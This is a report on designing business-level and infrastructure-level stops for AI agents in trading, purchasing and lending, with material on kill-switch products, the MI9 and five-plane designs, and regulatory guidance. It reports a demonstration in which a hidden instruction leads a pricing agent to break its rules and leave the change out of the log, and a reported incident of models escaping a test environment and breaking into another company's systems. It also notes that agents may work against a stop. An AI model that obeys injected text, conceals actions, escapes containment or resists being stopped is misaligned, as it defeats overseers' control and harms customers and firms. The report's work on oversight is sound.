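# Stopping AI agents in credit, hiring, contracts and collections: what pauses, what continues and who decides

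## What it means to stop a business action

Companies and public bodies use software to decide whether to grant a loan, which job applicants a recruiter sees, when to commit to a supplier and how hard to press a debtor. Employees once made these decisions themselves. Much of the software follows fixed rules, but some of it now consists of AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that carry out tasks by acting in other systems as well as producing text. A lender's agent may ask an applicant for documents, check them, and set an interest rate or refuse the loan without an employee opening the file.

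Stopping such software when it goes wrong can mean two things. In an infrastructure-level stop, an engineer ends the program, cuts its network access or revokes the credentials it uses to log in to other systems. A business-level stop restricts what the organisation does, through an instruction such as "send no new refusals". This report uses "stop-action" as the general term for an intervention that an organisation defines in advance and that keeps a named class of business actions from taking effect.

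Stopping an AI agent is different from stopping the business action it is working on. If an engineer shuts down a lender's agent at noon, refusals already in the mail queue may still go out at five, and an applicant whose papers the agent had half checked has nobody handling her file. The lender could instead hold back every refusal while the agent keeps reading applications and passes its results to a person. Vendors sell "kill switches" for AI agents, and the EU's AI Act provides for a stop button on high-risk systems, but halting a program doesn't hold back the queued refusals or assign anyone to the half-checked file.

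Some members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium gave the example of a kill switch that shuts off a system but also impedes payments across the financial system, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February. The consortium is a forum where the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, meet industry and academics.

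### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

A trading failure at Knight Capital Americas, which predates AI agents, illustrates the difference. Knight was a US broker-dealer, a firm that trades shares for customers and for itself, and it accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, describes the failure. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings. The system at fault, SMARS, was a conventional high-speed order router. It took a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled the parent.

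Knight had written new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was to start on 1 August 2012. The new code reused a flag, a yes/no marker on an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. The function originally contained a counter that tracked when a parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and did not retest the function. In the last days of July 2012, a technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

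On the morning of 1 August, flagged orders that reached the eighth server triggered the old function, which no longer had a counter to stop it and kept sending child orders. The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders in about 45 minutes. More than 4 million of them led to trades, for over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million.

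From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior people saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool did not display the limits, lagged when volumes were high, and was not connected to order entry.

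So the technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where that code was working. Flagged orders were still arriving, and they now triggered Power Peg on those servers too.

Going back to the previous version was a reasonable guess, because the trouble had started after new code went live and engineers commonly respond that way. But that repair depended on a correct diagnosis, which Knight's staff did not have. A business-level stop would not have needed one. An instruction to let no order leave the router for the market, and to cancel every order there that had not yet traded, would have ended the harm whichever server or piece of code was to blame.

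Where the block is placed matters, though. If Knight had only refused new customer orders, the old function would have kept sending child orders for the customer orders already in the system. The SEC found that Knight lacked a control at the last point before orders reached the market, as well as a simple check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Automatic controls were not new to Knight, which already had software that shut down trading for certain strategies of one trading group when losses or gains passed a limit.

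Disconnecting the router altogether, an infrastructure-level stop, would also have worked, and the SEC faulted Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to do it. Disconnecting it would have disrupted legitimate trading, since SMARS carried about one per cent or more of all trading in listed US shares and seven of its servers were at first handling orders correctly. That disruption looks small next to the $460 million loss, but someone must have the authority to accept it at 9:35 in the morning, before anyone knows the size of the loss. Neither stop would have reversed trades already made. Those called for compensating actions, which offset the effect of something that cannot be erased, such as selling shares bought by mistake.

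### Seven questions for every stop-action

Knight's staff had only minutes to work out questions that a firm can settle beforehand. There are seven of these questions, and a loan application illustrates each. Suppose a lender's agent has begun to misread self-employed applicants' income and refuse people who should get a loan.

The scope of a stop is the set of products, customers, decisions and steps that it covers. The lender might hold back refusals of personal loans to self-employed applicants without stopping mortgages or decisions about other customers. A narrow scope lets more of the business continue, but the lender has to be fairly sure where the fault ends, which Knight's engineers got wrong.

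The next category is cases in progress, which are the applications, offers, contracts or accounts that are unfinished when the stop comes. An applicant who sent in her tax return yesterday keeps her place in the queue, and an offer the lender has already made stays open until its stated date. When a company simply switches the agent off, the harm tends to occur in these cases, because the people concerned hear nothing.

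A fallback must then take over the work, whether it is people, fixed rules or an earlier model. At the lender, two underwriters could read the applications from self-employed people by hand and tell applicants to expect a slower answer. An earlier version may not have been tested recently, even if it is tempting because it is already in place. Nobody had tested Knight's old code, for example, since 2005.

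A trigger is the event, measurement or request that sets off the stop. An automatic trigger acts through software, with no human decision at that moment. For example, the lender's software might hold all refusals to self-employed applicants once their refusal rate doubles within a day. The threshold is hard to set because an advertising campaign that draws in many weak applications could raise the rate just as a fault would, causing a false stop, which is a stop set off when nothing was wrong. A threshold high enough to rule out false stops would let real errors continue for longer.

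Stop authority is the recognised power to order a stop, and a named person, a role or an outside party can hold it. The lender could let the duty manager in its loans department order the hold without waiting for the head of credit. If another company provides the agent, the contract also has to settle what that provider may stop and what the lender, as deployer, may stop for itself. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued in 2024 that trading algorithms need internal stop limits and outside human oversight with a kill switch, and that the manager is accountable for what they do. He was giving a personal view, which Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep* reported.

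Restart authority, the recognised power to end a stop, need not belong to the person who can stop the action. At the lender, for example, the head of credit risk might be the only person who can let the agent send refusals again, after a test on a sample of old files. It makes sense to separate the two powers because whoever sees a problem first should be able to stop the action easily, while restarting it requires evidence that the fault is gone. A manager whose targets suffer from the pause is badly placed to judge that evidence.

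Remediation means finding and correcting the wrong decisions made before anybody noticed the problem. The lender retrieves every refusal of a self-employed applicant since the agent's last update, has underwriters decide each one again, and writes to the people it wrongly turned away. It can do this only if its records show which decisions the agent made and what information it used.

### How trading rules made stopping a duty

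The SEC relied on Rule 15c3-5, the US market access rule, which it had adopted in November 2010, before the accident. The rule requires brokers with market access to have controls reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits for a customer or the firm. The firm must review those controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. A screen that shows the damage afterwards does not meet the rule, because the controls must stop orders before they enter the market.

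Before the rule began to apply in July 2011, Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied. The reviewers mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that each one worked. They did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned, and a list of existing controls could not show them that a stop was missing. Knight fixed only the system involved after a smaller accident in October 2011, when a trading desk generated live quotes from test data and lost nearly $7.5 million.

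Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* lists lessons from the order for other brokers, including that a firm should have controls to halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality". As an emergency measure, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it is connected to. It must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality* dates the present text from 3 January 2018.

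One firm asked whether it had to join up its systems so that a single button could cancel all orders in all asset classes, for its own trading and its clients'. In *Kill functionality* (2017), the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, described the duty by its result: the firm must be able to cancel any or all outstanding orders immediately. To comply, a firm must be able both to cancel every order and to cancel only one algorithm's orders. The duty to identify who is behind each order makes the narrower cancellation possible.

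Cancelling orders would not have been enough at Knight, because the router would have replaced them within moments. Knight needed both a way to cancel orders in progress, which Article 12 covers, and a way to stop new ones, which the US rule covers. Article 12 also leaves several of the seven questions open, including who may order the cancellation and under what conditions trading may resume.

Article 18 of a companion regulation, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017, FCA text), requires trading venues to have their own kill functionality, so an outside party can stop a firm's orders even if the firm's own controls have failed. Venues must use it when a member that is technically unable to delete its own orders asks them to, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, and after the market operator or the competent authority has ordered a suspension.

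### The Bank of England on AI agents in 2026

All these rules concern the orders of one firm at a time, but the Bank of England has begun to examine faults that many firms share. In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents which respond in similar ways to the same prompts could amplify swings in a market under stress. The Bank is experimenting with simulations alongside the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to see which features of an agent's design might produce herding. Breeden suggested that this work could also explore whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a meltdown.

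Breeden raised this as a question and did not say who would pull such a switch or who would reopen the market. She also said that trading firms for now mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. The concern has lasted, and Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the Financial Policy Committee's November assessment examined what happens when multiple agents react to similar information.

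Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey discussed intervention in an article at the end of September. Popowicz (2026) covered it under the title *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, but the remarks quoted in The National's *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (2026) fall well short of specifying a switch. Bailey wanted regulators to learn from incidents and near misses and then establish "credible points of intervention", with testing before formal regulation.

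Breeden's other remark is more relevant to lending or hiring. She said that relying on a human in the loop, a person who approves what the software proposes, for every action of every agent is "unlikely to be realistic". Members of the AI Consortium said in February that the practice was under growing strain as firms move agents from the back office to market-facing work. In June they observed that it may not be practical in all contexts, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). Both sets of minutes record members' opinions, not Bank policy.

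Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October, in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Where agents act without a person's approval, the stop has to catch errors that approval used to catch, and it has to work quickly. Consortium members warned in February that agents may shorten the time for decisions so much that kill switches and circuit breakers come under pressure. In June one of the consortium's workshops proposed that firms identify the type of failure, detect how it shows up in practice, establish the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and then apply predefined controls to contain it. Knight's losses grew while its staff were still diagnosing the failure, which is an argument for letting a temporary hold take effect before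 the diagnosis is complete.

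## How agent control software carries out a stop

The consortium workshop's proposal assumes a firm already has controls it can apply. The kill switches now sold for AI agents mostly act on the agent itself. They end its tasks, cancel its permissions or cut it off from the AI model it runs on. Researchers have proposed designs that act on only the single step an agent is about to take. The difference matters most when an agent is halfway through a task and a customer or supplier has already seen some of the results.

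### What the products switch off

ServiceNow, whose software runs internal workflows at large companies, made the broadest claim at its conference in May 2026, when chief executive Bill McDermott presented a kill switch in its AI Control Tower that he said could pause, redirect or stop any agent in a business in a single action. *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the demonstration, in which a hidden instruction told a pricing agent to ignore its pricing rules, set shipping to $1 and leave the change out of the log. One button revoked the agent's permissions, traced its actions across the systems it had touched and opened a top-priority security incident. These steps don't correct orders that customers have already placed with $1 shipping, so someone still has to find those orders and decide whether to honour the price.

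Techzine called ServiceNow's plan ambitious and technically very challenging, and the documented product is narrower than the claim. The Letter Two (2026) reported that ServiceNow planned the general release for August. According to ServiceNow's *AI Control Tower release notes* (2025), which the company has since extended to cover software for August 2026, the switch deactivates and reinstates agents on two Amazon services, Google's Vertex AI (with limited support) and ServiceNow's own platform. The Control Tower can also discover agents on Microsoft's and Salesforce's platforms, but the notes don't list those among the agents it can deactivate. A company may therefore need another way to stop some of the agents in its inventory.

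The ServiceNow switch can also revoke an agent's session tokens through Okta, a company that manages logins for people and software. A token is a temporary pass that a program presents to another system in place of a password. Okta also sells its own kill switch, and its product page says that revoking access cuts an agent off from connected resources "in a single action". But according to Okta's support documentation, an administrator has to disable three records by hand: those of the agent, the linked application and the authorization server that issues the tokens. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but Okta notes that existing ones stay valid until they expire unless the administrator revokes them too. The switch can't yet be triggered automatically. Okta has announced that feature and, until it arrives, advises customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep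 a written procedure.

Okta's switch covers only agents that log in through Okta. Okta notes that many AI coding assistants access business systems with keys stored in configuration files. Disabling three Okta records does not affect those keys.

MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business applications, blocks an agent at the gateway between the agent and its AI model. According to MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the software flags an agent that appears to leak personal data or exceed its permissions, but a person must review the flags before quarantining it. A quarantined agent can no longer reach the model through any gateway that enforces the quarantine policy. The Governance page has buttons to quarantine an agent and to restore its access, and the software logs who pressed which button and when.

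ServiceNow also uses the name "kill switch" for an automatic feature with a different purpose. *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a feature for agents that keep starting on the same records and running up charges. Under the default thresholds, a day counts as a breach when at least 25 records have each set off the same agent task five times, and the software acts after three such days in a row, which means at least 375 starts. It then only sends warning e-mails, unless an administrator has switched it to "enforce" mode, in which it deactivates the trigger that starts the agent. These settings may suit a feature meant to limit wasted charges, but an agent that wrongly refused 10,000 loan applicants once each would never set it off.

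### Approval gates and what happens when nobody answers

An approval gate is a stop that an organisation builds in before anything has gone wrong. The software halts before a particular action and waits for a person to approve it. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, suggests letting an agent read data freely and requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes. Financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which may mean several reviewers or a separate channel. Fixed rules should decide which approval an action needs, because text that misleads the agent could also mislead a second AI model into rating a dangerous request as harmless.

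AWS leaves the organisation to set a time limit for each approval gate. When the limit expires, the workflow can pass the request to another reviewer, escalate it to management or fall back on a safe outcome, typically blocking the action. Without a limit, the agent may wait indefinitely. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank transfer that a manager must approve within 60 seconds, after which the software can treat the missing approval as a violation and escalate it. On one Amazon service, a badly built approval step can also end the wait, because it blocks the routine health check and the platform ends the agent's session after 15 minutes.

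Blocking is a sensible default for a payment to an unknown account, because a reviewer's failure to respond only delays the payment. It works less well when someone is owed an answer. If a lender has promised a decision by Friday and the reviewer has gone home, blocking the agent's reply breaks the promise. The organisation has to choose the outcome for each kind of action, and it needs to know the relevant deadlines to do so.

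AWS also warns that reviewers who must check every action can tire and start approving requests without scrutiny. As a partial remedy, it allows standing approvals for routine operations if each is revocable and limited to a specific command or resource. These approvals complicate a later stop, because a manager's instruction to reviewers to approve no more price changes doesn't stop changes that already have a standing approval.

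### Designs for stopping an agent partway

Wang and colleagues developed MI9, a design for supervising agents while they run, in Barclays' model risk department, but they write in their own name. They warn that shutting an agent down abruptly can do harm. For example, terminating a trading agent halfway through a series of trades may leave the firm with a position it meant to hedge. They therefore propose four levels of containment and reserve termination for critical violations that these levels fail to contain.

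State-preserving monitoring, the mildest level, lets the agent keep working while the software collects more records and asks people to approve high-risk decisions. Planning intervention lets the agent finish its current task but blocks new plans and goals until someone has reviewed them. Tool restriction removes some types of tools or replaces them with read-only versions. Execution isolation moves the agent to a controlled environment, where its actions get realistic simulated replies and have no effect outside.

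The evidence for MI9 is mostly about detection. Wang and colleagues used Google's Gemini models to write 1,033 scenarios, generate the logs and judge the results, so no live agent took part. MI9 detected 99.81% of the violations, compared with 93.98% and 68.52% for two combinations of existing tools. It blocked only about 58% of the attempts as they happened, although the other two blocked 12% and 2%. The researchers did not measure whether levels such as planning intervention leave a business process in better order than a plain shutdown does, which is the purpose of having them.

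The six "interruption primitives" that Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, defines apply to single steps. One component, the reasoning plane, decides whether a step may go ahead, and controls on the network, identities, devices and data carry out the decision. It can respond in six ways:

- Pause suspends the agent where it is until a condition is met or a time limit passes.
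- Escalate sends the decision to a person, a more authorised agent or another workflow, and waits for the reply.
- Narrow lets the agent continue with fewer permissions.
- Modify rewrites the proposed action before it takes effect.
- Defer holds the action until a named condition is true, and makes a new decision if the deadline passes first.
- Rollback returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint and runs compensating actions for whatever has already taken effect.

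These definitions differ in what happens when nobody responds. A paused agent resumes once its time limit passes, so if a manager is too busy to respond, the pause only delays the action. The definition of escalate sets no time limit, so a case could wait indefinitely. Under AWS's guidance, a lack of response would normally block the action. A company that buys or builds a "pause" function should find out which of these outcomes it produces.

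Tallam wrote the decision-making core in software and tested it against simulated agents and systems. The software computed an agent's permissions correctly in all 5,000 randomly generated chains of delegation, and an average decision took roughly 5 to 15 millionths of a second. These tests don't show that a rollback works on a real purchasing or payment system, and Tallam describes rollback as the most demanding of the six. The design also depends on points in the agent's software where an outside control can intervene. All current agent software has such a point just before an action takes effect, but few products expose the agent's plan, so the control may have access only to the next step and not to the later steps that depend on it.

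Sources disagree about how readily operators should stop an agent on suspicion. MuleSoft argues that they should act early, because a single command restores the agent to its exact state before the stop, so a mistaken stop loses only seconds. Wang and colleagues designed their rule checks to let an occasional violation through when events arrive late or out of order, because they consider halting legitimate work by mistake to be often the worse error. MuleSoft's estimate holds for an agent that was rapidly using up computing time on its own, but it is too low for one in the middle of work that other people depend on.

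### A supplier's price change, stopped after the third of five steps

Suppose a manufacturer buys pumps at €50 each and uses an agent to handle suppliers' price requests. A supplier asks for €52, but the agent misreads the figure as €55. It updates the manufacturer's purchasing catalogue and tells the supplier that the company accepts €55. Before the agent amends open orders for 1,000 pumps and books the accounting entry, a buyer spots the mistake and someone orders a stop.

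The catalogue now shows €55 and the supplier holds an acceptance at €55, but the open orders are still priced at €50. What happens next depends on the type of stop.

| Type of stop | Open orders and accounting entry | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling the agent and revoking its tokens | Neither step happens | Conflicting prices, and nobody assigned to finish the work |
| Disabling the agent's Okta records only | Both steps may happen before the tokens expire | Possibly €55 everywhere |
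| State-preserving monitoring | Both steps happen unless a reviewer objects | €55 everywhere if the reviewer misses the error |
| Planning intervention | Both steps happen, as part of the current task | €55 everywhere, but no new price requests start |
| Tool restriction or narrow | Neither step happens if the agent loses write access to orders and accounts | Conflicting prices, though the agent can still list the affected orders |
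| Execution isolation | Both steps happen only in simulation | Conflicting prices, and an agent whose own history may show the task as complete |
| Pause, escalate or defer | Both steps wait | Conflicting prices, and a task that can resume |
| Modify | Both steps happen at €52 | Correct orders and accounts, but €55 in the catalogue and the notice |
| Rollback | Neither step happens | €50 in the catalogue, and a supplier who has already read the notice |

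Planning intervention works badly here because it lets the agent finish its current task, which suits cases where that task is sound and only the next one is in doubt. Finishing may well be right for a trading agent that has bought shares and is about to hedge them. Here, though, finishing would apply the wrong price to 1,000 more pumps, at €3 too much each.

Most of these stops also leave the catalogue price at €55. Employees and automatic reordering software keep ordering from the catalogue after the agent has stopped, so new orders are placed at the wrong price. The first compensating action is to restore the price to €50, or to block orders for that pump until someone has confirmed the price. The purchasing team then has to find and amend every order placed at €55 in the meantime.

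Nobody can unsend the notice. The compensating action is a second message that identifies the first, states the right price and asks the supplier to confirm it. A rollback can't settle whether the manufacturer may still withdraw its acceptance of €55, which is a question of contract law. If the agent updated the accounts and the open orders before its tokens expired, the accounting team posts a reversing entry and the purchasing team changes the orders back. If it didn't, there is nothing to reverse, but an employee still has to amend the orders to €52 once the company has agreed to that price.

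Tallam bases rollback on the saga pattern, an established way of splitting a long transaction into smaller ones, each with its own compensating transaction. Sagas usually undo the latest step first. Here that would mean writing to the supplier while the catalogue still generates orders at €55, so someone who knows the purchasing process has to choose the sequence. Tallam also acknowledges that compensation becomes hard when several agents work on the same data. A reordering agent may have bought pumps at €55 between the mistake and the rollback, and Tallam doesn't specify how software would detect the conflict.

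The design sorts actions in advance by whether an organisation can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and it requires explicit authorisation for the last group, in which Tallam includes executed payments. The manufacturer could apply the same idea by reordering the steps. If the agent first amended the orders and prepared the accounting entry, and a buyer then approved the notice to the supplier, a stop after the third step would leave only internal records to correct.

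MuleSoft says that restoring an agent needs no manual data repair, but this applies to the agent's own state, not the catalogue. If nobody corrects the catalogue price before restoring the agent, the agent may resume where it left off and amend the open orders to €55.

The repair also depends on records of the agent's last actions before the stop. In each of 2,000 trials, Tallam deleted one record from a log of cryptographically linked entries. Checking the links revealed 88.2% of the deletions but missed those at the end of the log, where the last actions before a stop would appear. Regularly attesting the newest entry raised detection to 100%.

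### Whether a switch for agents controls the business

ServiceNow says its switch provides business continuity for users. The functions in its release notes are deactivating agents, reinstating them and revoking their tokens. An administrator can do all three without knowing which suppliers are waiting for an answer or when they need it. Continuity would also require a list of the agent's open price requests, showing the step each had reached, its deadline and the employee who takes over.

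The available scopes also correspond to parts of the software rather than to business decisions. MuleSoft lets an operator stop one request, one session, one agent or a whole tenant, which is an organisation's entire share of the system, but it doesn't offer a stop on "price increases above 5%". If the manufacturer's agent also confirms delivery dates, disabling it stops the confirmations too. Disabling it also doesn't block price increases completely if two other agents and a purchasing clerk can accept them. A business-level stop on price increases therefore belongs in the purchasing system, at a point that every acceptance has to pass. The block should also be where the agent can't change it, because an agent may work against a stop, and the purchasing system meets that need.

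Some of the tools let a company define a stop by what the business does. Okta describes a purchasing agent that may approve invoices up to $10,000, with the limit checked at each approval. Lowering that limit to zero would pause the agent's invoice approvals and leave the rest of its work running. Tallam ties approval to an action's effect instead of its name, so a rule on paying out money to customers covers both refunds and account credits. For either tool to work this way, someone must first write down which effects matter, and every relevant system must enforce the rule. Tallam expects companies to underestimate that work because many of their protections exist only as habits.

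Technical staff usually have the power to stop an agent. Okta's procedure requires an administrator, and MuleSoft's requires someone with permission to manage its gateways. ServiceNow's list of interim controls, published while customers were waiting for the Control Tower's switch, includes one exception. An employee working on a record can cancel the agent's workflow on that record without an administrator role. That employee is likely to know who is waiting for the result. But cancelling one workflow doesn't prevent the next, and only an administrator can deactivate the trigger or switch off the agent.

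Restarting gets less attention. MuleSoft tells users to confirm that a quarantined agent is safe before they restore it, but lets them decide how to check. Restoring an agent requires the same permissions as quarantining it. In ServiceNow's feature for repeated starts, turning a trigger back on resets the count, so an unrepaired fault can continue for another three days before the software deactivates the trigger again. MuleSoft recommends practising a stop and a restore on an agent outside live operation. This tests the stop and restore controls, whereas banks also test whether the backup process can handle the work.

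## Credit: when a bank's lending agent is switched off

In November 2026 the Hindustan Times reported that several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening control over their AI agents. The banks were reacting to a July incident in which experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The report's unnamed sources said no bank had yet had a similar incident.

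Four sources said that banks are reviewing kill switches that would disconnect a faulty agent from other systems and identify any processes it had created. Only one said that banks are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, and the report doesn't describe any of these tests or name a bank that has run one. A test could mean that two underwriters decide 20 old files by hand or that the whole loans department works for a day without the agent, but only the full day would show how fast a queue builds up.

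In lending, those processes might include sending a reminder letter or running a second credit check that the agent has scheduled for next week. According to one source, banks also need to record which systems an agent accessed, what it did and whether a person approved it.

### What 230 bankers said about their preparation

Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and advice to banks, surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April 2026, at institutions ranging from community banks to those with more than $50 billion under management. One question was which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared for. Kill-switch protocols made up 34% of the answers, and reporting AI failures to regulators made up 38%. American Banker added the two figures for its headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, although the article itself describes the question correctly.

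The answers can't support that headline. Respondents named a single weakest area, so a banker whose employer has a kill switch but has never rehearsed using it could have chosen kill switches, and one whose employer has no switch could have chosen reporting. The survey also counted individual respondents, not banks. Of these, 79 considered kill-switch protocols their bank's weakest area and 87 chose failure reporting. Wolters Kluwer (2026) also overstated the result in a press release of 28 May, which described the 34% as respondents who said that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place".

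Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), the full report on the survey, also shows where professionals think AI carries the highest risk of harming customers or causing trouble with regulators. Collections and recovery came first with 35.22%, ahead of credit risk and underwriting with 25.22%. Lending narrowly led collections, by 33.04% to 30.43%, when the survey asked where agents pose the greatest risk because people check too little of their work. The report attributes the concern about collections to weaker protections, since a refused applicant receives a notice under established disclosure rules, while a customer in arrears has fewer protections of that kind. The survey measured opinions about risk and did not count cases of harm.

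### India asks for a switch, and US guidance leaves agents out

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank and banking regulator, has gone further than its US counterparts in writing stops into its guidance. On 24 June 2026, it published a draft of its *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) for comment, addressed to banks, other lenders and credit information companies. The draft covers any tool that materially affects business decisions, even a spreadsheet that sets loan rates.

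Paragraph 60 of the draft calls for "override, suspension, or deactivation mechanisms, including kill-switch arrangements" for AI models but doesn't define these terms. In lending, an override would naturally mean that an employee changes one decision, a suspension would mean that the lender pauses the model, and a deactivation would mean that the lender takes it out of service.

Under paragraph 43, a lender's continuity plan should cover a model that is unavailable, fails or performs worse than before, and should provide a fallback such as manual work or a substitute. Including worse performance is useful because a lending model can keep producing decisions on time while their quality falls. Under paragraph 14, if a model's risk exceeds the lender's risk appetite (the amount of risk its board has agreed to accept), the lender should act in good time, for example by tightening controls, restricting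 the model's use, repairing it or retiring it, and should report to the board's risk committee. Restricting use comes closest to a business-level stop, since a lender could keep the model for small loans and stop using it for mortgages.

The draft assigns each model an owner, a developer, a validator who is independent of both, and an approver. The board's risk committee must also approve high-risk models before the lender uses them. But the draft doesn't specify which of these people may switch a model off. Under paragraph 62, staff who oversee AI models should be able to challenge, override or escalate doubtful outputs, but the paragraph doesn't mention suspending the model.

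Dhruv Garg, a lawyer who founded the Indian Governance and Policy Project, criticised the draft for letting each lender decide how risky its models are. In ThePrint's *A human firmly in the loop* (2026), he argued for a uniform high-risk rating for lending and underwriting. The draft uses the rating to guide continuity planning, so a lender that rates its loan model as low-risk may prepare a less thorough fallback for use if the model is switched off.

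The RBI issued the final guidance on 3 December. According to Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility*, the guidance kept the kill switches but set no date for implementation, and the RBI declined requests for uniform standards on kill switches and supplier contracts. *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the final text also adds requirements for AI that can act on its own, including human oversight and checks on its outputs. A committee of senior managers now approves high-risk models instead of the board's risk committee. Indian lenders should therefore have a kill switch, but each lender decides what its switch stops and who may use it.

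In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on 17 April 2026. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and banks are to rely on their own risk management for such systems. The guidance therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not an agent that collects an applicant's documents, requests the score and sends the refusal.

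The agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, even for conventional models, but they may still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC, which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The agencies have promised to ask banks for information about their use of AI. In *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, Duffus and May (2026), who both work for Wolters Kluwer, expect no binding rule soon.

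### What happens to applications, loans and credit limits

Suppose a US lender's agent checks documents, decides on loans, releases the money and adjusts credit card limits. The lender finds a fault and switches the agent off. The effect on each customer depends on how far they are in the process.

New applicants can still fill in the form on the lender's website unless someone closes it. Closing it lets them know at once that they should try another lender. Otherwise their applications wait in a queue, and the law limits that wait. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a consumer's completed application to notify her that it has approved the loan, refused it or made a counteroffer. A letter saying the application is still under review doesn't meet the deadline.

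Pending applications are harder to take over because the agent has already done part of the work. It may have asked an applicant for her latest tax return, and she may send it to an inbox that only the agent reads. Her application could then be complete, and the 30 days running, without any employee knowing. If an application is still incomplete, the lender can request the missing information in writing and set a reasonable deadline. Someone therefore has to sort the pending applications into complete and incomplete soon after the agent is stopped.

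Intermediate checks would make that sorting easier. The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs* reports that Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority, wants people to check AI credit assessments at numerous points in an automated process, not only at the end. She was talking about routine oversight in the EU, where the AI Act also places duties on credit scoring. But such checks also help if the agent stops halfway, because an underwriter can resume from the last point a colleague confirmed instead of starting the file again.

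Loans that have been approved but not yet paid out need different treatment. A couple with an approved mortgage may have to pay the seller on Friday. A pause on new decisions needn't affect them, but shutting down the agent will if it also makes the final checks and releases the money. The lender should assign an employee to these payments first. If the agent has approved people who can't afford their loans, this is also the lender's last chance to review those approvals before it pays out the money. Whether it may still withdraw an approval depends on the loan's terms and on contract law.

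If the lender pauses further cuts to credit limits, existing customers keep their current limits and the lender carries somewhat more risk in the meantime. The pause doesn't restore limits that the agent has already cut by mistake, and a customer may discover the cut only when a shop declines her card. Regulation B generally treats lowering one customer's limit as an adverse action, and the lender must notify the customer within 30 days, with exceptions such as accounts in default. If the agent lowered 3,000 limits and the lender switched it off before the notices went out, someone has to send the notices or, better, check the cuts and reverse the wrong ones.

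### Refusing everyone, approving everyone and waiting

The loan system needs an outcome for each application while the agent is off, and every outcome favours somebody. If the lender receives 2,000 applications a day and a sound agent would approve 1,300 of them, refusing everyone would turn away 1,300 qualified people a day. Regulation B also entitles refused applicants to specific reasons, and the lender would have none related to their finances.

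If the lender approved everyone, it would lend each day to 700 people it would normally refuse. If the average loan is $8,000, that comes to $5.6 million a day, and some of the borrowers would end up with debts they can't repay. Word would probably spread, so the next day's applications might be worse.

Waiting harms some applicants more than others, although it looks neutral because it treats everyone alike. An applicant who wants to refinance an old loan can usually manage for two weeks. Someone who needs a car to get to work may take a more expensive loan elsewhere, so the delay has the same effect on her as a refusal.

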